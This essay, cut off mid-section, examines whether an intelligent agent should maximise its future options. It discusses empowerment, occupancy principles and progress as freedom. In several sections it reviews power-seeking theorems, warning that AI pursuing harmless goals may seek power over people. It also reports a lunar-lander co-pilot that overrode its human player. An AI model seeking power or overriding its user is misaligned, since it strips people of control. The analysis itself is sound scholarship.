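# Should a general intelligence maximise its future possibilities, or only the useful ones?

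## What does it mean to make future possibilities an objective?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence, physics and cybernetics (the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback) hold that an intelligent agent acts, or ought to act, to have more possibilities later. In the strongest form of this view, the agent has no other goal, and food, money and points in a game matter only because they let it do more afterwards. Someone designing a general intelligence could therefore give it the objective of increasing its own future possibilities. Critics reply that a count of possibilities includes many useless ones, and that an agent should seek more freedom only among useful actions.

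### Agents, options and horizons

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Its state is everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next, and this determines which actions the agent can take. An action sequence is a list of actions taken in order, and a reachable outcome is a state of the world that at least one action sequence can produce. An option, or possibility, is anything the agent could bring about from its current state, whether or not it ever does. The objective is the quantity the agent tries to maximise. If that quantity depends on options, someone must also choose the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks when it measures them.

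Suppose a traveller is staying at an inn with two roads leading from it. One leads to a junction an hour away, where three more roads run to three villages, each an hour further on. The other leads to a hamlet an hour away, where the road ends. Wherever she is, she can walk along a road or wait for an hour. She has no errand and wants only to have as much as possible open to her when she arrives. Which road should she take?

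| Horizon on arrival | Junction: action sequences | Junction: places she can end up | Hamlet: action sequences | Hamlet: places she can end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 hours | 45 | 6 | 15 | 6 |

How much better the junction looks depends on what she counts and how far ahead she looks. Many sequences end in the same place, because some include an hour of waiting (an idle action) or a walk out and back (a reversing action). The junction offers more sequences than the hamlet at every horizon in the table, but it no longer offers more places at three hours, since that is long enough to leave the valley and get to any village on the map. But if a landslide closed the valley road behind her, the hamlet would offer her only one place at any horizon.

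In the formal work, too, "keep the most options open" is an incomplete instruction without a horizon. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that their measure of an agent's options reflects only features of the world that the agent's actions can reach within the horizon. An object that the agent could pick up and use adds nothing to the measure until the horizon is long enough to include it, and then the value jumps. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) adds that an agent looking a short way ahead will generally act differently from one looking a long way ahead.

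### The proposal

The simplest version of the proposal is that an agent should act so that more can be done afterwards. Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics, stated it as an ethical imperative near the end of his lecture *On Constructing a Reality* (von Foerster, 1973): "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He argued from biology that a nervous system regulates its own regulation, and that a living organism is in that sense autonomous. He then reasoned that if I alone decide how I act, I am responsible for what I do, and that once I accept that other people are as real as I am, neither of us is the centre of the world. He presents the imperative as an ethical consequence of this, but he does not explain how community leads to the imperative and gives no rule for counting choices.

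A recent statement comes with a rule. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, take up a principle on which agents act so as to spread themselves as widely as they can over future paths of states and actions, "with no preferences or epistemic targets". No outcome counts as desirable in itself, and the agent does not seek information for its own sake either. The measure of spread is entropy, which is larger the more evenly an agent's behaviour falls across the courses open to it. An agent with *n* actions before it gets the most entropy by choosing among them evenly, and the amount is then the logarithm of *n*. For the traveller, whose actions have predictable results, the most she can collect over a fixed number of hours is the logarithm of the number of action sequences in the table, so the principle sends her to the junction. (Mylonas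 and Moreno-Bote have no sharp cut-off at a horizon. They shrink the weight of each later step by a constant factor, which does much the same job.)

In their test world, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid and loses a unit of energy with each step. It can eat in two opposite corners when there is food there. At zero energy it dies, which means it can only stay where it is forever. The agent's objective includes no penalty for dying, but the agent still avoids death because having only one available action generates no further variety, so that state has a value of zero.

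### Describing, helping, and being the point

Writers on the subject tend to conflate three claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that intelligent behaviour can be described as keeping options open. The second is that keeping options open is a good way of getting other things. The third is that the agent's final objective should be to have more options. Philosophers would say that options have instrumental value if the second claim is true, because they help to achieve something else, and final value if the third is true, because they are worth having for their own sake.

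The board game Othello shows the difference between a description of behaviour, a means and a final objective. Klyubin and colleagues mention that mobility, the number of distinct moves open to a player, is a powerful rule of thumb in the game. An observer might quite accurately describe a strong player as keeping her mobility high. Mobility is also a good means, since a player with few moves is soon forced into bad ones. But the winner is whoever has more discs when the game ends. At the last move, a player whose final objective was mobility would have no reason to prefer winning to losing, because nobody will have any moves afterwards either way.

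The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross defends a bold version of the descriptive claim. In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, he suggests that upright walking, tool use and social cooperation are side effects of a process aimed at maximising future freedom of action. His evidence is that a simple simulated process, which pushes a system towards states of high causal path entropy (a measure of how widely its possible future paths spread out), reproduces model versions of behaviour from animal intelligence tests. If this result holds, such a process is enough to produce the behaviour in those models, but that doesn't show that anything similar happens in people and apes, or that anyone should build a machine that way.

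The case for valuing options as a means is more modest and easier to accept. Klyubin and colleagues observe that sugar lets a bacterium live longer and swim to more places, that rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and that money gives a person more options. They propose a general measure of options as a guide to survival where more specific drives "have not (yet) been established". A creature that does not know what it will need does well to stay flexible until evolution has singled out those needs and specific drives can take over.

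*Agent-centric learning* (2025) starts from instrumentally convergent goals, meaning goals that help with a wide range of final goals, and proposes an agent's power to bring about diverse futures as a candidate for a "general-purpose objective". The paper's reason is still instrumental, since it treats this power as a proxy for preparedness. That reason no longer applies once the agent knows what it is preparing for. If the traveller is a doctor and somebody falls ill in the hamlet at the dead end, she should go there. An agent that values options as a means will give them up to help the patient, but one that values them for their own sake has no reason to, unless the visit leads to more options later.

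In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) claim without reservation that an agent's final objective is to occupy future paths rather than to pursue reward. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote extend this principle. On this view, food is fuel for further movement, and survival matters only because a dead agent can't occupy any more paths.

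It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is maximising its future possibilities or pursuing a goal. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes agents of the first kind as exploring aggressively while still appearing to pursue goals. In the four-room world that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built, the path-occupying agent heads for food with hardly any variation when its energy is low, as one would expect of an agent whose goal was food. When its energy is plentiful, it wanders through all four rooms, whereas an agent rewarded for eating spends most of its time around one food source.

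The dispute is about whether having more future possibilities is the final objective. A critic can accept that much clever behaviour looks like keeping options open, and can advise anyone with an uncertain future to keep some open, but still deny that having more options is the goal in itself. The literature is not always clear about which of these claims is at issue. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote propose in one place that agents *act* according to their principle and in another that they *should*, and they also cite as an advantage that the principle keeps agents alive.

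### The rival view, and what an objective counts

The rival view is that only options in a useful class should count. Von Foerster seems to have leaned towards it in later life. Pangaro's tribute to him, *Invitation to Recursioning*, reports that he disliked hearing his "choices" turned into "options", because "options" suggested a large number of arbitrary variations. He wanted, on this account, a set of viable alternatives, each a path to effective action given our goals. Pangaro, a software designer who knew von Foerster, was reporting a private conversation in 1998, twenty-five years after the lecture, and the published imperative to increase choices contains no such restriction.

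Dodig-Crnkovic (2020) makes a similar point in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative*, against researchers who read the imperative as an instruction to a computer to maximise the number of reachable future states. She replies that maximising does not determine which of the many choices are good, and that people need criteria for this, which they work out in dialogue with one another.

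*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) illustrates the worry with a small example. An agent chooses once between READ, whose result is certain, and NOISE, whose result is a coin toss. Nothing more can happen after either action. The example scores the agent by the occupancy principle, with equal weight on the variety of its actions and the unpredictability of their results. NOISE gets a bonus of log 2 for its random result and READ gets none, so the best policy is to choose READ one time in three and NOISE the other two. If unpredictable results are given no weight, as in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulations, the bonus disappears and the agent chooses both actions equally often, so it still has no reason to prefer READ.

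Counting only useful possibilities can reverse a ranking. Within an hour of arriving, the traveller can be in five places if she chose the junction and in two if she chose the hamlet. If she is the doctor, and the only outcome that counts is being at the patient's bedside in the hamlet, the count is zero for the junction and one for the hamlet. But somebody has to judge what is useful, and counting everything is attractive in large part because it spares designers that judgement. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ask whether a robot vacuum cleaner should be rewarded for the weight of the dust, its volume, or the energy saved, and they regard most such decisions as arbitrary.

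An agent has three distinct sets of options: those it can take, those it is allowed to take (its permitted set), and those its objective counts. If a private track runs from the hamlet over the hill and a sign forbids walkers, the traveller can use the track, but doing so is outside her permitted set. That prohibition doesn't determine whether her objective counts the track. If the track is counted, the hamlet becomes more attractive because of a trespass she is not allowed to commit. Waiting for an hour is both possible and permitted, but a restricted objective might give it no weight.

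Permission and objective can also come from different people. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), an address to family therapists in Paris, von Foerster contrasted "Thou shalt", which one person says to another and which he took to be the origin of moral codes, with "I shall", which a person can say only to himself. He repeated the imperative in that address, but Dodig-Crnkovic quotes him later regretting that he had not worded it as an order to himself alone. An engineer who writes it into a machine is telling another agent how to act, which von Foerster came to be wary of doing.

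Even with abilities and permissions fixed, two similar objectives can value the same options differently. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare plain action entropy with a version that measures how far the agent departs from a default of choosing evenly. With plain entropy, the traveller can score up to log 5, about 1.61, at the junction, where she has five actions, and up to log 2, about 0.69, at the hamlet, where she has two. With the relative version, the best she can score in either place is zero, so she has no reason to prefer the junction.

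Objectives also differ over whether an option counts when the agent has it or only when the agent uses it. Klyubin and colleagues count what an agent could do. Their measure, empowerment, is the most information that an agent's actions could transmit to what it later senses, and they compute it without considering how the agent actually behaves. A traveller who sat at the junction all her life would keep a high empowerment score, but she would score zero on the occupancy principle because she never varies what she does.

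### Increasing and preserving

Von Foerster said "increase", but people often hear "preserve". The Open University's teaching material on the imperative explains it as acting in ways that do not limit activities. In the talk that Amara's *A new equation for intelligence* transcribes, Wissner-Gross says that intelligence acts to maximise future freedom of action, "or keep options open", as though these were the same. But the aims differ once the traveller reaches the junction. If she only has to preserve her options, she can stop there. If she has to increase them, she must look for something to add, perhaps a fourth road. If she has to maximise them, she can never stop while any addition remains possible.

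Preserving options is the less demanding aim, but it needs a baseline. Options can disappear while an agent does nothing, as when the last ferry leaves, so the designer has to decide whether the agent should protect the options it has now or only avoid destroying those that would otherwise have survived. Preserving also can't mean keeping every option within reach, because walking to one village takes the agent further from the others. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) leans towards preserving. It compares its objective to impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings, and it considers the options of the people around the system. But the quantity it constructs aggregates those people's power, and an agent that maximises this quantity has reason to increase it as well as protect it.

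## Why would more possibilities be a good objective?

Four arguments for this objective recur in the literature. The first is that options help with almost any goal. The second is that an agent that does not yet know its goals should stay flexible. The third is that designers who use this objective do not have to list human values. The fourth is that evolution has favoured organisms that avoid traps. Only the first argument is supported by a body of theorems, and the other three all depend on it at some point.

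### Options help with almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, popularised the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that a few goals are useful for reaching a very wide range of others. If this is right, we can predict that an intelligent agent will pursue those few goals even if we don't know what it ultimately wants. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists some of the proposed goals, including staying alive, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gathering resources and information, and keeping one's options open. Tarsney thinks that many if not all of them are forms of power, by which he means the ability to influence how things turn out.

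Turned into a case for an objective, the idea gives this argument:

1. More options make an agent better able to achieve almost any final goal.
2. An agent should aim at whatever makes it better able to achieve almost any final goal.
3. Therefore an agent should aim at having more options.

Most writers who defend premise 1 do so to warn that an AI system that seeks power to achieve a harmless goal might end up with power over people, not to recommend the conclusion. But the premise is the same whether one fears such a system or wants to build it, and one can try to prove it.

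### Counting the goals that favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known proof. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

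Their measure of options, which they write as POWER, is the average of how well the agent could do across many possible goals. Let R(s) be the reward at the agent's present state s, and V(s) the most discounted reward it could collect from s onwards if it acted perfectly. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor in front turns a total over all future time into something like a reward per step, which stays finite however patient the agent is.

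The traveller at the inn can serve as an example if we make a few changes to her map. Suppose landslides close each road behind her, nobody can stay at the junction, and she will live permanently in the first settlement she reaches.

```
inn --> hamlet
inn --> junction --> village A
                 --> village B
                 --> village C
```

Suppose also that the reward of each settlement is an independent random number, evenly spread between 0 and 1. In the hamlet she gets the hamlet's reward forever, which averages 1/2. At the junction she can pick the best of three villages, and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. So POWER is 1/2 at the hamlet and 3/4 at the junction, at any discount factor.

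These figures depend on the distribution. If she is the doctor and only the hamlet, where her patient lies, has any reward, the hamlet has a POWER of 1 and the junction a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER. They therefore define "most goals" in a way that doesn't depend on picking a convenient distribution, by shuffling rewards. Reassigning any reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way produces a collection of functions called its orbit. Each function in the orbit counts as one vote for the action that is best under it.

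In the doctor's case, shuffling the rewards amounts to moving the patient. If the patient were in the hamlet, the doctor should take the hamlet road. If he were in any of the three villages, she should go to the junction. Moving him to the inn or the junction makes no difference in the long run, since she can't stay in either. The junction is therefore the better choice for three of the four locations that matter.

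The general proof works by pairing votes. If a reward function makes the hamlet the best place to end up, swapping the hamlet's reward with village A's makes the junction road the right one. Each vote for the hamlet therefore has its own matching vote for the junction, so the hamlet can never win a majority. The proof depends on a symmetry in the map. Some swap of states must turn the smaller set of places where the agent can end up beyond the hamlet into part of the larger set beyond the junction. These places must also share no states with any other long-run outcome worth choosing, where an outcome can be a single resting place or a cycle of states. Under these conditions, for every reward function, at least as many members of its orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

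This version holds for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues have another for impatient agents, but it requires a stricter symmetry: everything the agent can do after one action must include a copy of everything it can do after the other. The traveller's map lacks this symmetry because the junction adds an hour to her journey.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the size of the majority grows with the number of symmetries. In a toy world with four resting states, one of them a dead end, they raise the guaranteed share of each orbit that favours avoiding the dead end from a half to three-quarters. In the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and living leads to thousands of others, they suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million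 would make it best to die at once.

The theorem isn't trivial, because having more POWER is different from acting well. Suppose a traveller can take a lane that runs straight to villages A and B, or a longer road that passes the turning to village C before it joins the lane. The longer road leaves three villages open and has a POWER of 3/4, against 2/3 for the lane. Yet if she minds delay at all, and each village is equally likely to be her favourite, the lane is the better choice two times out of three. Turner and colleagues give an example with this structure to show that seeking POWER can be a detour for most goals.

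### How far power is the default

The theorem covers agents that act perfectly in finite worlds and always know which state they are in, with rewards that add up over time. Tarsney asks how much of the result holds without the assumptions about reward. His agents follow a decision tree to one of at least three final outcomes. At each point, an agent has a set of available lotteries, each assigning a probability to every outcome, and it chooses the one with the highest expected utility. He assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be preferred, and that any pattern of utilities is possible except indifference between all outcomes. He calls such an agent random and compares four senses in which one situation might give it more power than another.

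| Situation X gives more power than situation Y if | A random agent offered the two will |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | more likely than not choose X |
| X extends Y's set of lotteries in every direction | choose X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers once one relabels the outcomes, and more | be at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends Y's relabelled set in every direction | more likely than not choose X |

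So premise 1 is true in several precise senses, but many pairs of situations don't fit any row of the table. Suppose two carters offer the traveller a lift to one of the four settlements. The first lets her rule out one settlement, then picks one of the other three at random, with equal probability. The second lets her name a favourite and takes her there with probability 1/2, and to each of the others with probability 1/6. If she would be perfectly happy in three of the settlements and miserable in the fourth, her expected utility is 1 with the first carter and 5/6 with the second. If only one settlement would suit her, it is 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Neither carter clearly offers her more power. Tarsney uses a choice of this form to prove that no complete ranking of situations can predict what random agents will tend to do; one has to know something about their goals.

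He adds that the problem is smaller for an agent that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless its other prospects were already very good or it had to sacrifice a great deal to try. He expects us to learn much less from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power and seeking it means giving up other good things.

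In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow is more sceptical. He argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. Even having more options can be a burden, since they take longer to think about and may make other people resentful. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources on the way.

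He imagines an intelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about how things come about as well as how they end. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But he does find biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose that an agent is offered five different prizes, one each day, and that taking one ends the game. If its desire for each prize is an independent draw from the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it will wait on the first day with a probability of 4/5.

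This agrees with what Turner and colleagues found about choices between paths. But a bias towards further choices differs from a bias towards resources, technology or survival, and Gallow finds no general bias towards those. He also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either. Thorstad questions the theorems more directly in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney reads him as holding that they give no strong support to fears of an AI catastrophe.

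### The missing step

Suppose premise 1 is true without qualification. If premise 2 is about instrumental value, the conclusion is sensible advice to an agent that already has a goal. If premise 2 is about final value, premise 1 gives no reason to accept it, because premise 1 explains only why options are good for agents that want something other than options. It doesn't follow that options are good for an agent that wants only options.

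The gap is easy to see in the formula for POWER, which averages only rewards from goals. If the traveller gets the same reward everywhere, so that she doesn't care where she ends up, the hamlet and the junction have exactly the same POWER. A larger set of lotteries is worth no more to such an agent than a smaller one. Tarsney has to exclude such agents by assumption, on the ground that an agent indifferent between all outcomes has, in effect, no final goals.

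A designer can write a reward function that rewards an agent for being in states with many options, so a defender might answer that the agent under discussion wants options and isn't indifferent. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer that reward function to the doctor's. Turner and colleagues show what perfect agents tend to do once they have a reward function, not which one a designer should install.

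### Not knowing what one will want

The argument from ignorance looks stronger, because it concerns an agent that will have a goal but doesn't know it yet. Such an agent should keep its options until it finds out. The economist David Kreps modelled a similar case, in which people choose a menu before they know their own tastes. We can calculate the value of this flexibility on the traveller's map. If she will learn at the junction what she wants, going there is worth 3/4 to her and going to the hamlet is worth 1/2, so she should give up at most 1/4 to keep the three villages open.

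The argument is sound, but it depends on how likely the various goals are, so counting them is not enough. If the doctor has heard that her patient is in the hamlet with a probability of, say, 0.6, she should go there, even though three of the four places he might be lie the other way. Turner and colleagues accept that some members of an orbit are more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions.

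Flexibility also has more than one meaning. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports the researcher David Abel's proof that no agent can maximise both empowerment and its mirror image, plasticity, which is the influence of what an agent senses on what it does. An agent that is waiting to learn its goals surely needs some of each. It needs control over its surroundings so that it can act once it knows its goals, and it needs to let its surroundings change it so that it can learn.

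An option doesn't make an agent more flexible if the agent can't find it. Someone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning number, but it would be odd to say she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe a state from which three final outcomes are possible, though the agent can reach two of them only by picking one particular action out of an astronomically large number. This state has more POWER than one with two outcomes that are easy to find, but an agent that learns by trial and error would do better in the second state.

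Most importantly, the argument no longer applies once the agent learns its goal, as the doctor did when called to the hamlet. And an agent that will never have any goal except to have more options has no unknown future goals.

### An objective without a list of values

In an early paper on empowerment, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave a practical reason for maximising possibilities. They complained of "having to design and tweak the functions on a case by case basis", meaning the utility functions that specify what is worth having for an agent. Empowerment needs only sensors, actuators and a world that connects them, so the same definition works for any body in any environment.

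That is convenient, but designers must still choose a horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. They also construct two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. POWER avoids both problems, but it requires designers to choose a distribution of reward functions, and so to decide which goals matter.

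Convenience is a weak reason for choosing an objective. Maximising paperclips also needs no list of human values, and it would work in any environment with metal. Anyone who defends maximising options because it is convenient must also argue that options are a good substitute for the values left off the list, which returns to the claim that options help with almost any goal.

### Evolution and traps

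According to the evolutionary argument, organisms that wander into places they can't leave have fewer descendants. But reproduction happens far too late to guide behaviour along the way. Jacob Cannell estimates in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that a human reproduces about a hundred billion cycles of neural activity after birth. Evolution would therefore have favoured a more immediate drive that stands in for reproduction, and a drive to keep options open is a plausible candidate. Cannell quotes a hypothesis from Salge and colleagues that evolved organisms "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment".

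Even if the hypothesis is correct, it means only that organisms behave *as if* they had this aim when they have no specific goals. Cannell himself notes that empowerment can't be the only thing organisms value, or they would never mate. One commenter on his essay adds that people and animals do things out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that this increases their options. They want the fun itself, regardless of why they evolved to want it.

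It is also doubtful that seeking more choices keeps an agent out of traps. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with leaving, so other things being equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play. Nor does an agent need a special drive to avoid traps, since the Pac-Man result shows that almost any goal it can serve better alive than dead is enough.

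### Acting for goals nobody knows yet

Cannell has the best reply to the problem of the missing step, because in his proposal the machine and the goals belong to different parties. An AI system would have the empowerment of human beings as its final objective, and human beings would have whatever goals they have. Options would then be the only thing the machine cares about and still be a means to something, namely what people want. (Which people, and at whose expense, is a separate matter.)

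He avoids giving the machine people's values directly because nobody knows them well enough. Human values are complicated, and they change. Any error in a model of them grows with time, and a forecast of what people will want in the distant future should spread its probability over a vast range of utility functions. He then argues that over a long enough horizon, the best plans for nearly all of those functions begin the same way, by gaining knowledge, wealth, health and influence. A machine that secured these for people would serve their long-term values without having to know what those values are.

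The middle of this argument closely resembles POWER, which also averages over goals one can't tell apart in advance. But he goes well beyond what Turner and colleagues prove when he claims that, as an agent becomes more patient, the plan that maximises power approaches the plan that maximises almost any reasonable utility function. Their theorem guarantees only that a majority of goals favour the larger set of options, and no amount of patience extends that to all goals. On the traveller's map, a quarter of the possible goals favour the hamlet however patient she is.

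Commenters on the essay raise the more practical objection that options are useful only if one eventually uses them. A machine designed only to maximise my empowerment would have me accumulate resources and never use them. Its objective would count against a submarine trip that cost me money and left me with nothing to do for a day but look out of the window. One commenter cites an experiment in which Yuqing Du and colleagues gave people playing a lunar landing game an automatic co-pilot, whose objective combined the game's reward with the player's empowerment. When empowerment had too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have reduced what the player could do next.

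Cannell replies that the game is too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work waiting on the surface, landing safely would keep the most options open. That may be right about landing, but the machine would still have to decide when the pilot should use up the options she had gained by landing. Cannell concedes that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want and that a machine would have to learn their short-term values from them directly, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

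Another commenter objects that the values which diverge most from empowerment are the ones that matter most. Two civilisations might follow the same plan for a thousand years, growing richer and more capable, and then use what they had gained for different ends. If the early steps suit nearly every goal, we can't use them to judge which goal is worth pursuing. Cannell expects those values to change as people change, and thinks fixing them now could be disastrous. But anyone who wants them to change for the better already cares about more than the number of future options.

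Unlike the other arguments, his shows that when a machine acts for people whose distant goals nobody can specify, increasing their options can be a reasonable final objective for it, provided that something else determines when it should let them use those options up. This is because those people will want particular things, so the argument depends on goals outside the objective. It doesn't support an agent that seeks options for itself and has nobody to use them.

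## Is growth in available actions the same as progress?

Some writers defend the pursuit of options without asking what goals the options serve. They hold that progress is having more options. On this definition, a society makes progress if its members can do more than they could before. If that is right, a machine that increased people's options would produce progress however people used them.

### More choices every year

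Wissner-Gross claims in Edge's *Engines Of Freedom* that technological revolutions have always increased human freedom along some physical dimension. Domesticated crops let people spread out in new ways and live at higher densities, and engines gave them new speed and strength. He expects an artificial intelligence revolution to produce machines that can compute every remaining way to increase freedom of action within the laws of physics. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* places AI in a similar series, after stone tools, farming and engines, but compares them by their importance for production.

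The words "along some physical dimension" make the claim rather easy to satisfy. Farmers can feed more people in a valley than hunters can, but a family with crops in the ground can't follow the herds. It has gained freedom along one dimension and lost it along another, and whether it has more overall depends on how we combine the two. Wissner-Gross suggests a common scale when he writes that wealth is arguably just a measure of freedom. But on that scale an option's weight depends on what people will pay for it, and people pay more for what they want more, so the measure already includes the kind of value judgement that a plain count of options was supposed to avoid.

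Kevin Kelly (2014), who helped to launch the magazine *Wired*, makes a more cautious case in *The Technium*. He accepts that every new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves. His example is a stone hammer, which someone can use to kill or to build. He thinks the two powers roughly cancel out, but that the hammer also gives people a new choice between them, which is a good in itself. In his view, each such choice tips the balance very slightly towards good, and the gains compound. If people's choices grew by 1% a year, they would multiply by 2.7 in a century and by about 21,000 in a thousand years.

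Kelly gives choice final value here, since he counts the new choice as good whatever people do with the hammer. But he also says that this value is tiny, so it could not make up for a tool that did noticeably more harm than good. His conclusion therefore requires weighing the good uses against the bad ones first.

Kelly's evidence that life is getting better comes from how people behave. In Edge's *What Are You Optimistic About?* (2007), he says that people head unwaveringly towards more options, and he later gives the example of people who leave beautiful country homes for cities. But someone who moves to a city to work as a nurse moves for one particular option, and she would have moved even if the city had offered fewer options overall, as long as it offered that job. Kelly grants that people move for many reasons, but he takes choice to be the main one.

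### What people have reason to value

In *Development as Freedom*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) defines development as expanding the real freedoms that people enjoy. He contrasts this with views that identify development with national product, personal income, industrialisation or technological advance. Growth in income can be a very important means to freedom, but people's freedom also depends on schools, health care, and political and civil rights.

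Sen agrees with Kelly that freedom is more than a means. Gasper and van Staveren quote his statement that the expansion of freedom is both the primary end of development and its principal means. But he disagrees with Kelly about which options matter, and counts only the freedoms "we have reason to value".

Suppose a region gets a mobile phone network in a year when the harvest fails. People can now send millions of messages that they couldn't send before, and they can't get enough to eat. If people die of hunger, even a plain count of available actions will eventually fall. But if everyone survives, the count may well go up. Sen would give more weight to the hunger, because people have much more reason to value being fed than being able to send the millionth message.

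"Have reason to value" also differs from "want". A girl whose village has never had a school may not want to read, but she has reason to value being able to. The distinction lets Sen criticise a society whose members have learned to want very little. It also means somebody has to judge what people have reason to value, and an official might judge badly for them. Sen faced the same difficulty in his formal work on ranking sets of options.

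### Four hard cases

A new weapon lets its owner do something that nobody could do before, so it adds at least one to the number of available actions. Kelly could say about it what he says about the hammer, but Wissner-Gross has a better answer, which is that destructive acts tend to be hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom of action. If having the weapon adds one option and using it would destroy a million, the weapon lowers the expected number of options once the chance of its use exceeds one in a million. This is a good reply, provided that the count includes the victims' options.

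It doesn't cover every weapon, though. A device might cause a minute of agony from a distance and leave no injury. The victim would lose a minute's worth of options, while the owner could use the device for years. People would give up a great deal under the threat of it, which would lower the count, but the agony would be bad even if nobody ever used the device as a threat. Harming people is different from reducing their options, and a definition of progress based only on options leaves out the harm.

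A different problem arises if a shop goes from selling one toothpaste to selling a thousand that differ only in the shade of the cap. Customers can now make 999 purchases that they couldn't make before. Someone who equates more available actions with progress could count distinguishable results instead of actions. Empowerment works roughly like this, since it depends on what the agent later senses. But customers can tell the shades apart if they look closely. Choosing among a thousand caps carries about ten bits of information, while choosing whether to take a medicine carries one, so by this measure the choice of cap would count about ten times as much. The measure could exclude differences that nobody has reason to care about, but that would mean adopting Sen's restriction.

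People can lose an old skill because they have found a better one. In Rough Type's *God, Kevin Kelly and the myth of choices*, the writer Nicholas Carr objects that progress takes options away as well as adding them. If Homer were born today, Carr says, he would not be able to compose his epics in his head. Kelly replies below the post that he never denied such losses. He accepts that the makers of buggies and whips lost their trade, and claims only a tiny net gain after subtracting everything that people can no longer do.

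Carr was attacking a strict definition of progress, while Kelly was defending a loose one. On the strict definition, people make progress only if they can still do everything they could do before and something new, so nobody has to count options. But losing a single craft is enough to fail this test, and I doubt that any large change in history would pass it. On the loose definition, you subtract losses from gains, so you have to decide how many options to count for reciting an epic from memory and how many for using a word processor.

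The defender's easiest reply is that a better skill can produce every result the old one did, and more, but whether a skill is better depends on first deciding what it was for. A commenter on Carr's post recalls an architect in Dublin who moved from paper to computer drawing in the late 1990s. On paper he had worked at the real scale of the sheet, so he could see at once whether the composition worked. If the software can produce every sheet that the drawing board could, he has lost options only if his way of working counts as well as the finished drawings.

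Kelly's standard shifts when Carr presses him. Carr says that nobody can know whether a baby born today would be more likely to fulfil its potential if technology advanced quickly, slowly or not at all. Kelly answers that people picked at random from ten years ago had a better chance of fulfilling theirs than people from a hundred or ten thousand years ago. He may well be right, but fulfilling one's potential is much closer to what Sen measures than to a number of choices. Carr also reports that Kelly himself keeps only the few technologies that help him in his mission. This is consistent with wanting society to have a long list of technologies, since other people have other missions, but it means the list is valuable because of the few that each person will pick.

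The last case is a discovery that nobody uses. If nobody knows about it because the only notebook is lost in an attic, a defender of the definition can deny that it gave anyone an option. If everyone knows about it but nobody can afford it, Sen would deny that it gave them a real freedom. But if people know about the discovery, could use it whenever they liked, and never do, it is still progress by the definition.

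A defender can reasonably accept this. A fire escape is worth having even if there is never a fire, and a stored vaccine protects people against a disease that may not come back. But people would use the fire escape or the vaccine if the need arose. A society might instead make a discovery every year that it would not use under any circumstances. It would satisfy the definition, but I find it hard to see what would be good about it.

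### The bottle nobody opens

An agent can end up in that position without meaning to. Suppose a stock of options starts at 1 and doubles each period its owner leaves it alone. Using the stock yields its current value and ends its growth. After *n* periods that value is 2ⁿ, so after five it is 32. If the owner knows the fifth period is the last, she should wait until then to use the stock.

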